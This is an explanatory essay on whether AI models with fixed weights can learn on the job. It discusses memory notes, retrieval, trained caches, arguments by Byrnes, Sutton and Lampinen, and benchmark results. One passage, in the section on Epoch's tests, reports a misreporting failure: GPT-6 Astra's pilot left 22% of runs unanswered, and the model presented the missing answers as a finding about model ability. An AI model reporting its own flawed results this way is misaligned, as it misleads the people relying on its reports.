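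Instruction files, like the AI editor's note about small talk, last longer than a single task. A programmer can keep such a file short by having it point to longer documents that the agent can open. A skill file explains how to do one kind of task, such as exporting a clip for social media. The scaffolding loads it only when that task comes up, so hundreds of skills take up little room in the context window.

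For larger collections, the scaffolding can use retrieval. It converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the current request, then copies the closest matches into the context. The method dates from 2020, and according to Transformer, ChatGPT and Gemini use it whenever they search the web. It works best when the request resembles the stored passage. If the host once asked the editor never to cut a guest's joke without checking, a request to shorten the third segment might not bring up that note, because the request doesn't mention jokes.

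Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, argued in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) that agents should learn from experience mainly by updating this kind of stored text. But Snorkel AI reports that plain in-context learning still beats more elaborate systems on a test built for the purpose, and that coding agents explore the same code again in every session.

### Training models to write better notes

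The essay *When Memories Get Good* offers an explanation for the poor results and proposes a remedy. It calls the remedy "prosaic" continual learning because it needs no theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the model writes short memories that stay in its context from then on, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German". It also writes detailed documentation, which it stores on disk and consults when necessary.

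Good notes are hard for a model to write. It has to identify what information a fresh copy of itself would lack, which means distinguishing what it read during the task from what was already in its weights. It also has to predict how the fresh copy will interpret the note. Developers have mostly rewarded models for finishing tasks, and a model can finish a task while leaving useless notes.

The remedy is to reward the notes too, through reinforcement learning:

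1. The model does a task, then writes memories and documentation.
2. A fresh copy receives them and does another task. In about 89% of cases the new task is similar to the first, in 10% it is quite different, and in 1% it is identical.
3. The training program scores the two runs together, subtracts a small penalty for the length of the memories, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply, and longer chains of tasks could teach it to correct old notes. All of this training happens before release, and afterwards only the notes change.

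This is a promising answer to the complaint that summaries lose the reasons for decisions. If a note doesn't explain why an optimisation is there and the next copy undoes it, the score falls, so training pushes the model to record reasons. Lambert described a similar scheme for compaction, in which the model decides when to shorten its history and training rewards it for keeping its scores up with as little text as possible. But such a loop can only teach the model to save what proves useful within the few tasks of a training run, so it would rarely reward recording a reason that matters four months later. It is safer to keep the full record on disk as well, which costs almost nothing, but the difficulty is then deciding when to consult it. The essay presents its training loop as an untested sketch and warns that a length penalty may lead to dense notes that people struggle to read.

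The essay assumes a model with a window of 1 million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. The model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, so the other half fills up in 50 days. The essay supposes that by then the developer will have released a better model that has a longer window and inherits and condenses the memories. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1* on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November. These gaps of ten to twelve weeks were somewhat longer than 50 days, and the window stayed at 1 million tokens, so any extra room had to come from shorter notes. That seems manageable, because the essay regards 1,000 tokens per task as very generous, and at a tenth of that rate the space would last more than a year.

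The essay concedes that notes give the model information but don't make it more intelligent, so real gains in ability come only with the next release. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka similarly said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that memory in the context mostly captures preferences and style and doesn't give the model new capabilities. How much this limit matters depends on the job. It matters little for an already competent editor who needs to learn one host's tastes.

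### Cartridges

Another option, between text and weights, is to train the cache. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora start with a document that many requests will refer to, such as a patient's medical record. Normally the model reads the document and caches a key and a value for every token in every layer. The researchers instead create a much smaller cache and train it by the same method developers use for weights, while keeping the model's weights frozen. They call the result a cartridge because a program can load and remove it like a game in an old console.

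The researchers first trained the cache to predict the document word by word. With a cache 125 times smaller than normal, the model could recite a financial report but do almost nothing else with it. They then had the model generate conversations about parts of the document, asking and answering its own questions, and trained the cache on those. Cartridges made this way matched the quality of an ordinary cache while using 38.6 times less memory. The method also worked on a text longer than the model's context window. A small Llama model with a 128,000-token window learned from a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. It translated nearly as well as a model 13 times its size that had the book in its context (36.1 against 36.3 on a standard measure).

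Epoch AI suggests that learned caches of this kind might hold tacit knowledge that a written summary would lose. That would answer part of Patel's case, but nobody has shown them doing this for a skill that builds up over months, and learning to translate from a grammar book is still learning from text. Cartridges suit material that changes slowly, because each one has to be trained in advance. A firm could train a new one each night from that day's work and keep corrections made since then in ordinary text. But people can't read a cartridge, so the firm would lose the main attraction of notes.

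### Lessons from other users

In August 2026, Patel was still unconvinced that notes could replace learning in the weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagined a base model that improves every day from millions of working sessions. With notes, by contrast, what an agent learns at one firm stays at that firm.

Inside a firm, text is easier to share than weights. Every agent can read the same file a minute after one of them changes it, and a manager can delete a bad lesson. Between firms, one obstacle is confidentiality, which affects weights just as much as text. Patel expects AI companies to subsidize customers who let the companies train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from customers who refuse.

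Volume is the harder obstacle. If a million agents each wrote down 1,000 tokens of lessons a day, they would fill a thousand of today's million-token context windows every day. Longer contexts won't catch up with that, and retrieval would find only the lessons that someone thought to look for. Training can absorb that much because it condenses many similar experiences into one general habit. Developers already do this slowly when they use what they learned from one version to train the next, and Raschka counted the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and 5.2 as a kind of continual learning. Because the weights stay fixed between versions, lessons reach the model some months late, and training misses whatever customers decline to share.

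Learning that belongs to one customer, however, is cheaper to keep as text than in a separate copy of the weights. Companies run models efficiently by using the same weights to answer thousands of requests at once, and Patel roughly estimates more than 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek-V3. A large corporation could keep its own copy that busy, but a single user's copy might need over a hundred times as much computing for each answer. Small trainable layers on top of shared weights would avoid most of that extra computing. Even if full learning in the weights worked, a weekly interview show would probably have to choose between such layers and a good set of notes.

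## Are there things a model with fixed weights cannot learn in principle?

Some researchers think that notes and long contexts, however well engineered, would not let a model learn a subject for which it has no concepts yet. An AI editor that learns one host's tastes has an easier task. It doesn't need new concepts, because its training data covered pacing, small talk and jokes.

### A learner and its imitator

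Steven Byrnes made the most detailed version of this case in March 2026. His standard examples of a learner are the human brain, AlphaZero (which mastered board games by playing against itself) and the deep Q network, a 2013 system that taught itself Atari games. Each can start with almost no skill and become expert, build new knowledge on old, and find strategies that nobody showed it. Byrnes thinks that longer contexts and better notes address a different problem, losing track of information. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she might become after 20 years in a field, and no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

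Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing. Byrnes uses the Atari game Breakout to consider whether a model could also pick up how people learn this way. A deep Q network starts with random moves. After each move it compares the points it predicted with what happened and adjusts its weights, and over a million steps it becomes good at the game. Meanwhile a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trains to predict the Q network's next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes doubts that the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the Q network could, until it played far better than any play in its training data.

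His essay compares the transformer with an ideal imitator, which considers every possible program and which no real computer could run:

| | Ideal imitator | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What it can choose from | Every procedure a computer could carry out | Whatever a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers |
| What it imitates | The Q network, including its weight updates | The same |
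| What it approaches with unlimited training | The Q network itself | The closest match that a frozen transformer can manage |

The Q network learns by changing its weights millions of times. The frozen transformer would have to do the same using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out in weights that change, which means running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

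Byrnes thinks a model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of introductory category theory, but not the process by which that person would spend years building a field that is missing from the training data. This limit applies to networks that someone could actually build. It isn't a logical limit, since the ideal imitator would succeed. Byrnes also does not conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence.

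### How much learning fits into one pass

In-context learning can be learning in a quite literal sense. Take the attention formula given earlier and leave out the exponential. Suppose the context contains examples xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, and the model must answer for a new case x. With the examples as keys, the answers as values and the new case as the query, an attention layer can output

η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

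where η is a constant. Now take a tiny separate model that predicts w·x, start it at w = 0, and train it for one step to reduce its squared error on the same examples. That step sets w to η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the tiny model's prediction for x is the same sum. The attention layer has done the work of a weight update without changing a weight.

A model with more layers can do more steps, but each model's number of layers is fixed. Llama 3 70B has 80, which allows something like 80 steps of this kind in one pass, however long the context is. The Q network took a million steps. Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a small number of learning steps, and compares this to what a group of human geniuses could learn in a minute.

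Byrnes imagines a model whose developers removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. They then put several textbooks on the subject into its context and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, because eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A student's brain changes over weeks of study until the textbooks' sentences become easy, whereas the model has to rebuild its understanding from the basics for every token it writes.

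Nobody has run this experiment. The nearest evidence is probably that models could translate Kalamang with a grammar book in their context. But those models had already learned what verbs and suffixes were, so using the book did not require them to build many new concepts on top of one another.

The main reply is that a model can write out its reasoning and read it back, so it doesn't have to finish thinking in one pass. A model with 80 layers that writes a million tokens can take up to 80 million steps in sequence. But results from the late layers return to the early ones only as text. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a million tokens carry about 2 MB, while the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB.

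One critic of Byrnes thought a model with fixed weights might learn about matrices by writing an explanation suited to its own early layers. The cached keys and values for that passage would then work much like updated weights. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) also treats the difference between context and weights as gradual, with raw text at one end and trained cache entries near the other, but it describes building a cache that keeps learning during use as an open problem. Byrnes answered that a model's own notes are just more textbook material, and that if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass, more text wouldn't help.

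The critic replied that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write unusually good explanations for itself, and to look for another explanation when one failed. The process could be slow and messy, as it was when humans developed linear algebra. Neither of them can settle the point by argument, but the experiment with the missing subject would be a fair test.

An agent with tools could also get around the limit by training another model. To master Breakout, for example, it could write the code for a Q network, train it and call it whenever it played. The Q network's weights would update, as Byrnes requires, while the agent's own weights stayed fixed. But the agent might not understand what the Q network had learned, which would matter more for a science than for a game.

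### Reinforcement learning and occasional fine-tuning

Developers train leading models by reinforcement learning on long tasks as well as by imitation. As the tasks get longer, a model that learns something early in a task and uses it later will score better, so training might produce a good learner. Byrnes replies with a broader claim, that no kind of training can teach a frozen network to do open-ended learning. Another reader supported him by pointing out that the limit on steps comes from the transformer's design and holds however the weights were set. This makes imitation largely irrelevant to Byrnes's argument, and it means that a different design, with a large internal state that carries over from one step to the next, might escape the limit.

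Several research teams have reported networks that learned how to learn by training on records of other agents' learning. Byrnes thinks the evidence is weak, because a network that quickly matches the final score of the agent it learned from may only have copied that agent's final strategy. Similarly, someone who watches a friend spend an hour discovering a video-game monster's weak point can then beat the monster in five minutes without having become better at discovering weak points. A proper test would cut off the records before the agent became good and check whether the network kept improving.

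One reader trained a small recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next, to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training records were 50 steps long, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100. That method requires storing only a count and an average for each machine, so the result shows that a network can acquire a learning rule by imitation, but doesn't show whether it can acquire one that has to store much more.

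The strongest reply to the claim that AI needs a new invention accepts most of what Byrnes says. It comes from another critic, who had long doubted that in-context learning alone would be enough but found that this view had led to bad predictions. The critic now leans towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough. On this view the weights have to change, but not constantly or by some unknown method. Byrnes would count such a system as a real continual learner. He doubts that language models could use these methods to get useful new concepts into their own weights, but he did not set out to defend that doubt. When a reader cited a new system that had made progress in mathematics, he noted that it relied on a proof checker to determine what was true, and otherwise chose to wait and see.

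Byrnes's argument therefore supports the strict reading of "necessary" for an AI that must create whole new fields without outside help. It gives much less support to the claim about jobs, because Byrnes thinks that someone who had spent a hundred years reading code could do a programmer's eight-hour task without learning anything new. On his account, fixed weights would rule out only the jobs that need concepts nobody has written down.

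### A world too big to learn in advance

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have a different reason to think that learning can't stop, which they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best way of acting even with infinite data. An early version appears in *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a page about a talk by Javed from the research institute Amii.

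In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that no single mind can model the world fully, because the world contains many other minds. Every agent must therefore work with severe approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. The agent has to adjust when it moves to another part or when its own part changes. A simulator can't supply everything in advance, because it won't include what a particular investor is thinking or how a particular robot's motors have worn.

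This seems right, but it leaves open where the adjustment has to take place. An agent that reads a file about its new employer has also adjusted its approximation. The interviewers suggested that weights could hold general skills while context held what was personal. Javed agreed that context could hold some of what was personal, but insisted that the weights must change too. He described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. This shows that a brain can replace a skill that had worked for decades, but it isn't clear how many office jobs require that. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the answer because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

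Attempts to make the hypothesis mathematical have not yet closed this gap. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, consider an agent that is part of the world it acts in, and therefore always smaller than it. They prove that such an agent does worse than it could if it stops learning, provided that it seeks what they call interactivity. In the version they can compute, this is roughly

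interactivity = Σₜ (error of a frozen copyₜ² − error of the learning agentₜ²)

where the errors are mistakes in predicting the agent's own future inputs and actions. An agent that stops learning is its own frozen copy, so the two errors are equal and its score is zero. The theorem follows largely from the choice of goal, and an employer wants finished work, not interactivity. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) similarly lists "never stop learning" among the properties that a good test environment should demand of an ideal agent. That is a requirement for the test, not a finding about the real world.

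*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that networks have far more capacity than their tasks need, and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that such networks should keep their basic features frozen and adapt only through a separate path that carries the context, because learning adds little to features that are already good enough and disturbs earlier tasks. In one small system, frozen random features scored 81.95% and trained ones 80.85%. The gap was wider on a standard set of small images, where they scored 45.2% and 37.6%. These are toy systems, but they show that the big world hypothesis depends on how large a model is relative to its task. A model with hundreds of billions of weights may be large compared with the job of editing one show and still small compared with the whole economy.

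Adapting through context has its own kind of forgetting. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves this for a simplified form of attention. The sum above shows how it can happen, because it includes every earlier example, even those from other tasks. If a certain kind of joke should be kept for one show (y = 1) and cut for another (y = −1), their contributions cancel and the sum favors neither choice. The attention in real models can focus more sharply on the relevant show, which should reduce this forgetting, but freezing the weights doesn't eliminate it.

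Even if the big world hypothesis is true, an agent that stops learning only performs worse than it could have. Human workers also fall far short of the best possible performance, and AI could do so too and still transform the economy. The hypothesis supports the weaker reading, that AI without continual learning costs more or does worse, and perhaps the reading that only some jobs need continual learning.

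### Forgetting less, but not building enough

Sutton thinks the right algorithm could eliminate catastrophic forgetting, while the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks developers have already reduced it a good deal without setting out to. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Lampinen argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems, partly because it studied small networks. Language models go through several stages of training on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. In larger networks, learning one task interferes less with others, partly because the weight changes for different tasks overlap less. Broad early training reduces interference further. Some knowledge that seems lost remains in the earlier layers, and retraining the output layer can recover it.

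Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning early learning makes later learning harder. Lampinen reports that common training techniques reduce this loss too, and that some researchers attribute part of it to the abrupt task changes in laboratory tests.

He thinks the remaining problem is cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks but do not learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience should allow. They can often pick up a task in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learn beyond that context. His complaint is close to Byrnes's, but he does not claim that fixed weights make such learning impossible. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise suggests that learning in the weights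 could form new abstractions, whereas learning in context mostly recombines old ones.

Lampinen sees two ways forward. Developers might combine existing methods, so that the model writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and later absorbs them into its weights through training. Or they might have to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights, which has no equivalent in the brain, where connections between neurons change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. He doesn't claim to know which is right. He also doubts that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal, because a model that learns a field less efficiently than a mathematician may still discover something new in it. His account therefore supports the view that fixed weights make learning less efficient, and he comes close to rejecting the view that they make some things impossible to learn.

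### One model, or a firm that keeps retraining

Byrnes's clearest example is a data centre sealed off for the equivalent of a hundred years. Human geniuses inside would develop new sciences and philosophies, but he thinks language models would not. But AI companies don't seal off their models. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release more than 400 new models in a century, and each could train on what people and earlier models had written since the previous one. A model with fixed weights might never grasp linear algebra from textbooks in its context, but its successor would have learned the subject in training.

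Retraining is a slow and expensive way to learn. Transformer compares it to repeating a whole driving course to learn parallel parking. But it does satisfy the requirement that something really update, and it satisfies much of what the big world hypothesis implies is needed. Javed counted the coding company Cursor's models as continual learners because Cursor updates their weights from many users' data, but he objected that this is inefficient, since a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. Notes can cover lessons that can't wait for the next release or that concern only one customer, unless the lesson needs a new concept.

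The harder question for the firm is who supplies the new concepts. At present people invent many of them, and models learn them from what people write. If AI systems took over the research, each generation would have to learn concepts that earlier generations had invented, and the doubt that Byrnes raises without defending would matter most. Researchers could test it by training successive models on their predecessors' discoveries, with no new human writing, and checking whether the models kept forming useful concepts.

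## What have models with fixed weights achieved, and where do they still fail to improve with experience?

On one broad test of paid work, the best score by a model with fixed weights rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. So much progress since Patel's first essay in June 2025 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that learning on the job is the main obstacle to useful AI. It is easier to reconcile with Patel's own version, because he expected AI to take over many tasks without holding whole jobs, and an agent can do well on this test without improving as it works.

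### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test, the *Remote Labor Index*, from finished work they bought from freelancers, mostly through Upwork. It has 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, data analysis and video. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and some took more than 100.

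An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass. The Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic have published later scores.

| Agent or model | Projects passed | Published by |
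|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The Center for AI Safety ran the three models inside Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, and nothing in the set-up it describes changes a model's weights. It did improve the scaffolding and increase the budgets, giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. These changes therefore account for part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. They seem less likely to explain the jump from 17.9% to 41.3%, since both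 figures come from one table and the two models came out about ten weeks apart.

The early failures had little to do with learning on the job. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliveries, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt files in 17.6%. In one typical case, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes. This fits Greenblatt's 2025 view that something other than learning held models back in most useful tasks.

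The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. If agents suffered badly from being unable to build up skill as they worked, they should have failed more often on these projects. However, some long projects are merely laborious, and a model can finish hours of digital drawing in minutes.

The Index also leaves out most of the work for which Patel thought learning mattered. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. They also made sure the brief and files contained everything the worker needed. An agent that scores 41.3% can do good work for many different clients on the first day, but the score doesn't measure how well it would work for the same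 client after a hundred days.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 test a different expectation, that models with fixed weights would run out of ideas on problems that take experts years. On 1 September OpenAI set a new internal model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). One of these problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents proved that solutions in three dimensions can develop a singularity, or "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts it. Credit for the result is disputed, but a computer has checked the proof.

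According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours, sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is an average of about 13 million tokens per agent, slightly more than the 12 million that a new employee might hear in six months of work. The tokens would have cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens. Greenblatt had expected developers to make up for inefficient learning by spending heavily on computing, and here OpenAI did so on a single problem.

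We can be less sure that the weights stayed fixed during those 88 hours than during the freelance projects. The model was not a released product, and a company could in principle train a model on its own failed attempts while the work went on. OpenAI has described an exchange of text. It gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and its researchers passed key ideas between the groups, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. People therefore helped decide which lessons to carry over. The result is good evidence that a large team of agents can build on its own findings for several days, but only suggestive evidence that it can do so with fixed weights.

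The proof also tells us little about video editing. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed the difference with Patel in mid-2026, before the proof. He imagined AI solving a great problem by noticing a link between two fields it already knew well. A model with superhuman breadth should be good at that, but a video editor doesn't need it. Or the solution might require what he called building a new mountain, a body of ideas that mathematicians would need before they could ask the right question. Fermat's Last Theorem required two. Sanderson thought this was further from what models could do, though it isn't obviously what an editor needs either. A proof that built a new body of ideas would count directly against Byrnes's argument about new concepts, but one that linked familiar fields would not, since Byrnes accepts that models can do a great deal with concepts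 they already have.

### Improvement while the weights stay the same

To see whether an agent learns from experience, we need to separate what it knew on release from what it has picked up since. Write s(w, m) for the score of an agent with weights w and memory m. The Remote Labor Index gives s(w, no memory) for one model after another. A test of learning has to keep w fixed and measure

gain = s(w, memory of earlier tasks) − s(w, no memory)

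Researchers at Berkeley, Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison built such a test, Continual Learning Bench, which Parth Asawa (2026) presented in *Beyond Static Intelligence*. They run each system through a series of related tasks twice, once keeping its memory and once wiping it after every task. Without the second run, a strong model that learned nothing could look like a better learner than a weak model that improved steadily.

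The tasks come from six fields: signal processing, software, epidemiology, poker, databases and sales forecasting. In the database task, the agent answers questions about an unfamiliar company's data. At first it needs many queries to find out how the tables are related, but by the tenth question an agent that learns should need far fewer. Then the researchers reorganise the database so that some of what the agent has learned is wrong, and it has to work out what to discard.

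Plain in-context learning ranked first, ahead of more expensive systems that select, summarise or file the experience, and it still led when Asawa took cost and gain into account. This supports Amodei's belief in long contexts more than it supports note-taking systems. But Asawa acknowledged that the tasks may have been too short to test the limits of the context window, and the first release mostly tested systems that manage text, so it doesn't show whether weight updates would do better. The talk gave rankings but no scores or human baseline, so it is unclear how much even the best system learned.

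The failures that Asawa described are more informative than the ranking. In the sales task, a model was told that its forecast was too high and lowered it. When told that the new forecast was too low, it went back to the first one instead of choosing a figure in between. In the epidemiology task, an agent had the right definitions in its notepad but wrongly attributed them to a different study. A bigger notepad would not have helped, because the definitions were already there. Sutskever's complaint that models draw the wrong lessons fits this failure better than Patel's complaint that they forget.

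In software, the codebase can also serve as memory. Patel suggested that AI advanced quickly in coding because the codebase preserves what models learned in earlier sessions. It also preserves their bad decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) is a benchmark that measures how coding agents degrade over long tasks done in repeated rounds.

### Learning a new game

The most striking evidence of learning with fixed weights comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use those lessons on harder levels. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to R&D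 World, every leading model scored below 1% when the test appeared.

In July 2026 OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark partly because of the official program used to run it. The program threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long, so the model kept working out the same game afresh. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. ARC Prize later made a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

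| Model | Games | What it kept as it played | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its reasoning, with summaries of older material | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Its reasoning, with summaries of older material | 99.9% |

For comparison, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when it kept more of its thinking, with no change to its weights and a sixth as much output. So at least some of the apparent inability to learn comes from the program running the model discarding what the model has worked out.

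ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra with its reasoning kept used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and it used about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Patel had estimated that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as people, and that may still be true. But within a short game, a trained model can now learn from less experience than most people need.

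These games are much more clearly defined than a job. Their rules never change, every level has a definite goal, and what the model learns about one game doesn't carry over to the next. Longer games are somewhat more realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished *Pokémon FireRed* by looking at the screen, and completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. Those runs show that a model can cope with a long or unfamiliar game, but not how much of its success came from learning along the way, because nobody ran the same model with its memory wiped.

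### Picking up a firm's way of working

Epoch AI tested models under conditions closer to those of a job, using its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard either.

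The models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up patterns from examples. In one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but missed what they had in common, and it produced a crowded chart where a human designer made a clean and simple one. Mowshowitz had proposed saving examples and supplying them again to deal with Patel's writing style. It's only one chart, but a video editor has to get this kind of thing right every day.

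Another failure came more from a lack of self-criticism. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent that kept careful notes would have recorded this false lesson and carried it into the next experiment.

Epoch now partly automates one task in its daily work, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test. The model already had this ability when Epoch started using it, rather than learning it through work there.

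### Retraining between releases

Nearly all the large improvements above came from new models, which had learned in the company's data centres before release. With ARC Prize's own program, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Fable 5.2 passed more than twice as many of the freelance projects as Fable 5.1. A copy of Fable 5.1 that had worked for a client since September had gained nothing from that work by November except whatever was in its notes.

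Retraining can be an alternative to continual learning or a slow form of it, depending on what the company trains on. If the new version learns only from tasks that contractors invented, it hasn't learned from experience in use, and retraining is an alternative. If it learns from real sessions with customers, the series of models learns continually, with an update every few months, even though no single model in it does. Companies rarely say how much of an improvement comes from each source. Patel thought in June 2026 that almost no experience from use reached the weights, which would make retraining mostly an alternative.

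An employer cares more about the result than its source. Suppose the interview show has spent ten weeks teaching an AI editor about its audience when a new version comes out. The firm can compare how well the old model performs with ten weeks of notes and how well the new one performs with none. If the new model performs better, the firm would have done better to wait than to teach the old one. But the firm can also give the old notes to the new model. Notes in plain language can be carried over to a new model, whereas weight updates made for one customer generally have to be redone.

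Retraining is a good substitute for experience when general skill can make up for missing local knowledge. A brilliant editor may cut a dull introduction without having seen any audience figures. But the editor can't work out from skill alone that a sponsor changed its mind last Tuesday, or that the host regrets a joke from episode 40. Most jobs include both work that general skill can handle and work that requires local knowledge. The Remote Labor Index shows that general skill is rising very quickly, but none of the tests above measures how much local knowledge a model accumulates over months.

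Because models depend on retraining, they would improve only as far as their notes and tools allowed if developers stopped releasing new ones. Human workers would keep getting better at their jobs. Patel's 2025 estimate of job losses was for that situation, which is less relevant to employers now that new models come out so often.

### Patel's forecasts in late 2026

Patel gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that forecast is still unresolved. Agents have become much better at the individual steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and scores 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic lists scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A success rate of about half is too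 low for tax returns, because clients want them to be right the first time.

Even if AI meets this forecast early, that will be fairly weak evidence about continual learning. Tax rules are written down, the receipts are files, and an accountant can do a new client's return without spending months getting to know the client. The job mainly requires careful computer use over a long task, and retraining has been making models better at that.

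Patel's forecast of even odds that AI will learn on the job by 2032 is a better test. By mid-2026 AI had taken over a small part of the editing. Patel said in a sponsor's message that the coding tool Cursor cuts the advertisements out of each episode for the Chinese video site Bilibili, a task an agent can do the same way every time. In November Patel still held that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

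Models can now make impressive videos without any practice. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 for something that would impress his readers. From that single request, it made a short film with a twist ending, which he judged to be as good as what a human expert could make using only code. He also told the model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year with almost no work from him. It considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Patel had said that no simulator could teach a model to start a business, but this model took the first steps right away. It will take months to see whether it can learn from how customers respond.

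Mollick's film is another example of good first-day work, but Patel's forecast concerns what the editor understands after six months. At the recent pace of releases, no model stays the newest for that long. A fair test would either keep one version in the job for six months while better ones came out, or give each new version the previous one's notes and treat them all as one editor. The second test is closer to what a firm would do. Success would show that retraining and notes together can hold a job, but not that either could do it alone.

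## Could AI research be automated before continual learning is solved?

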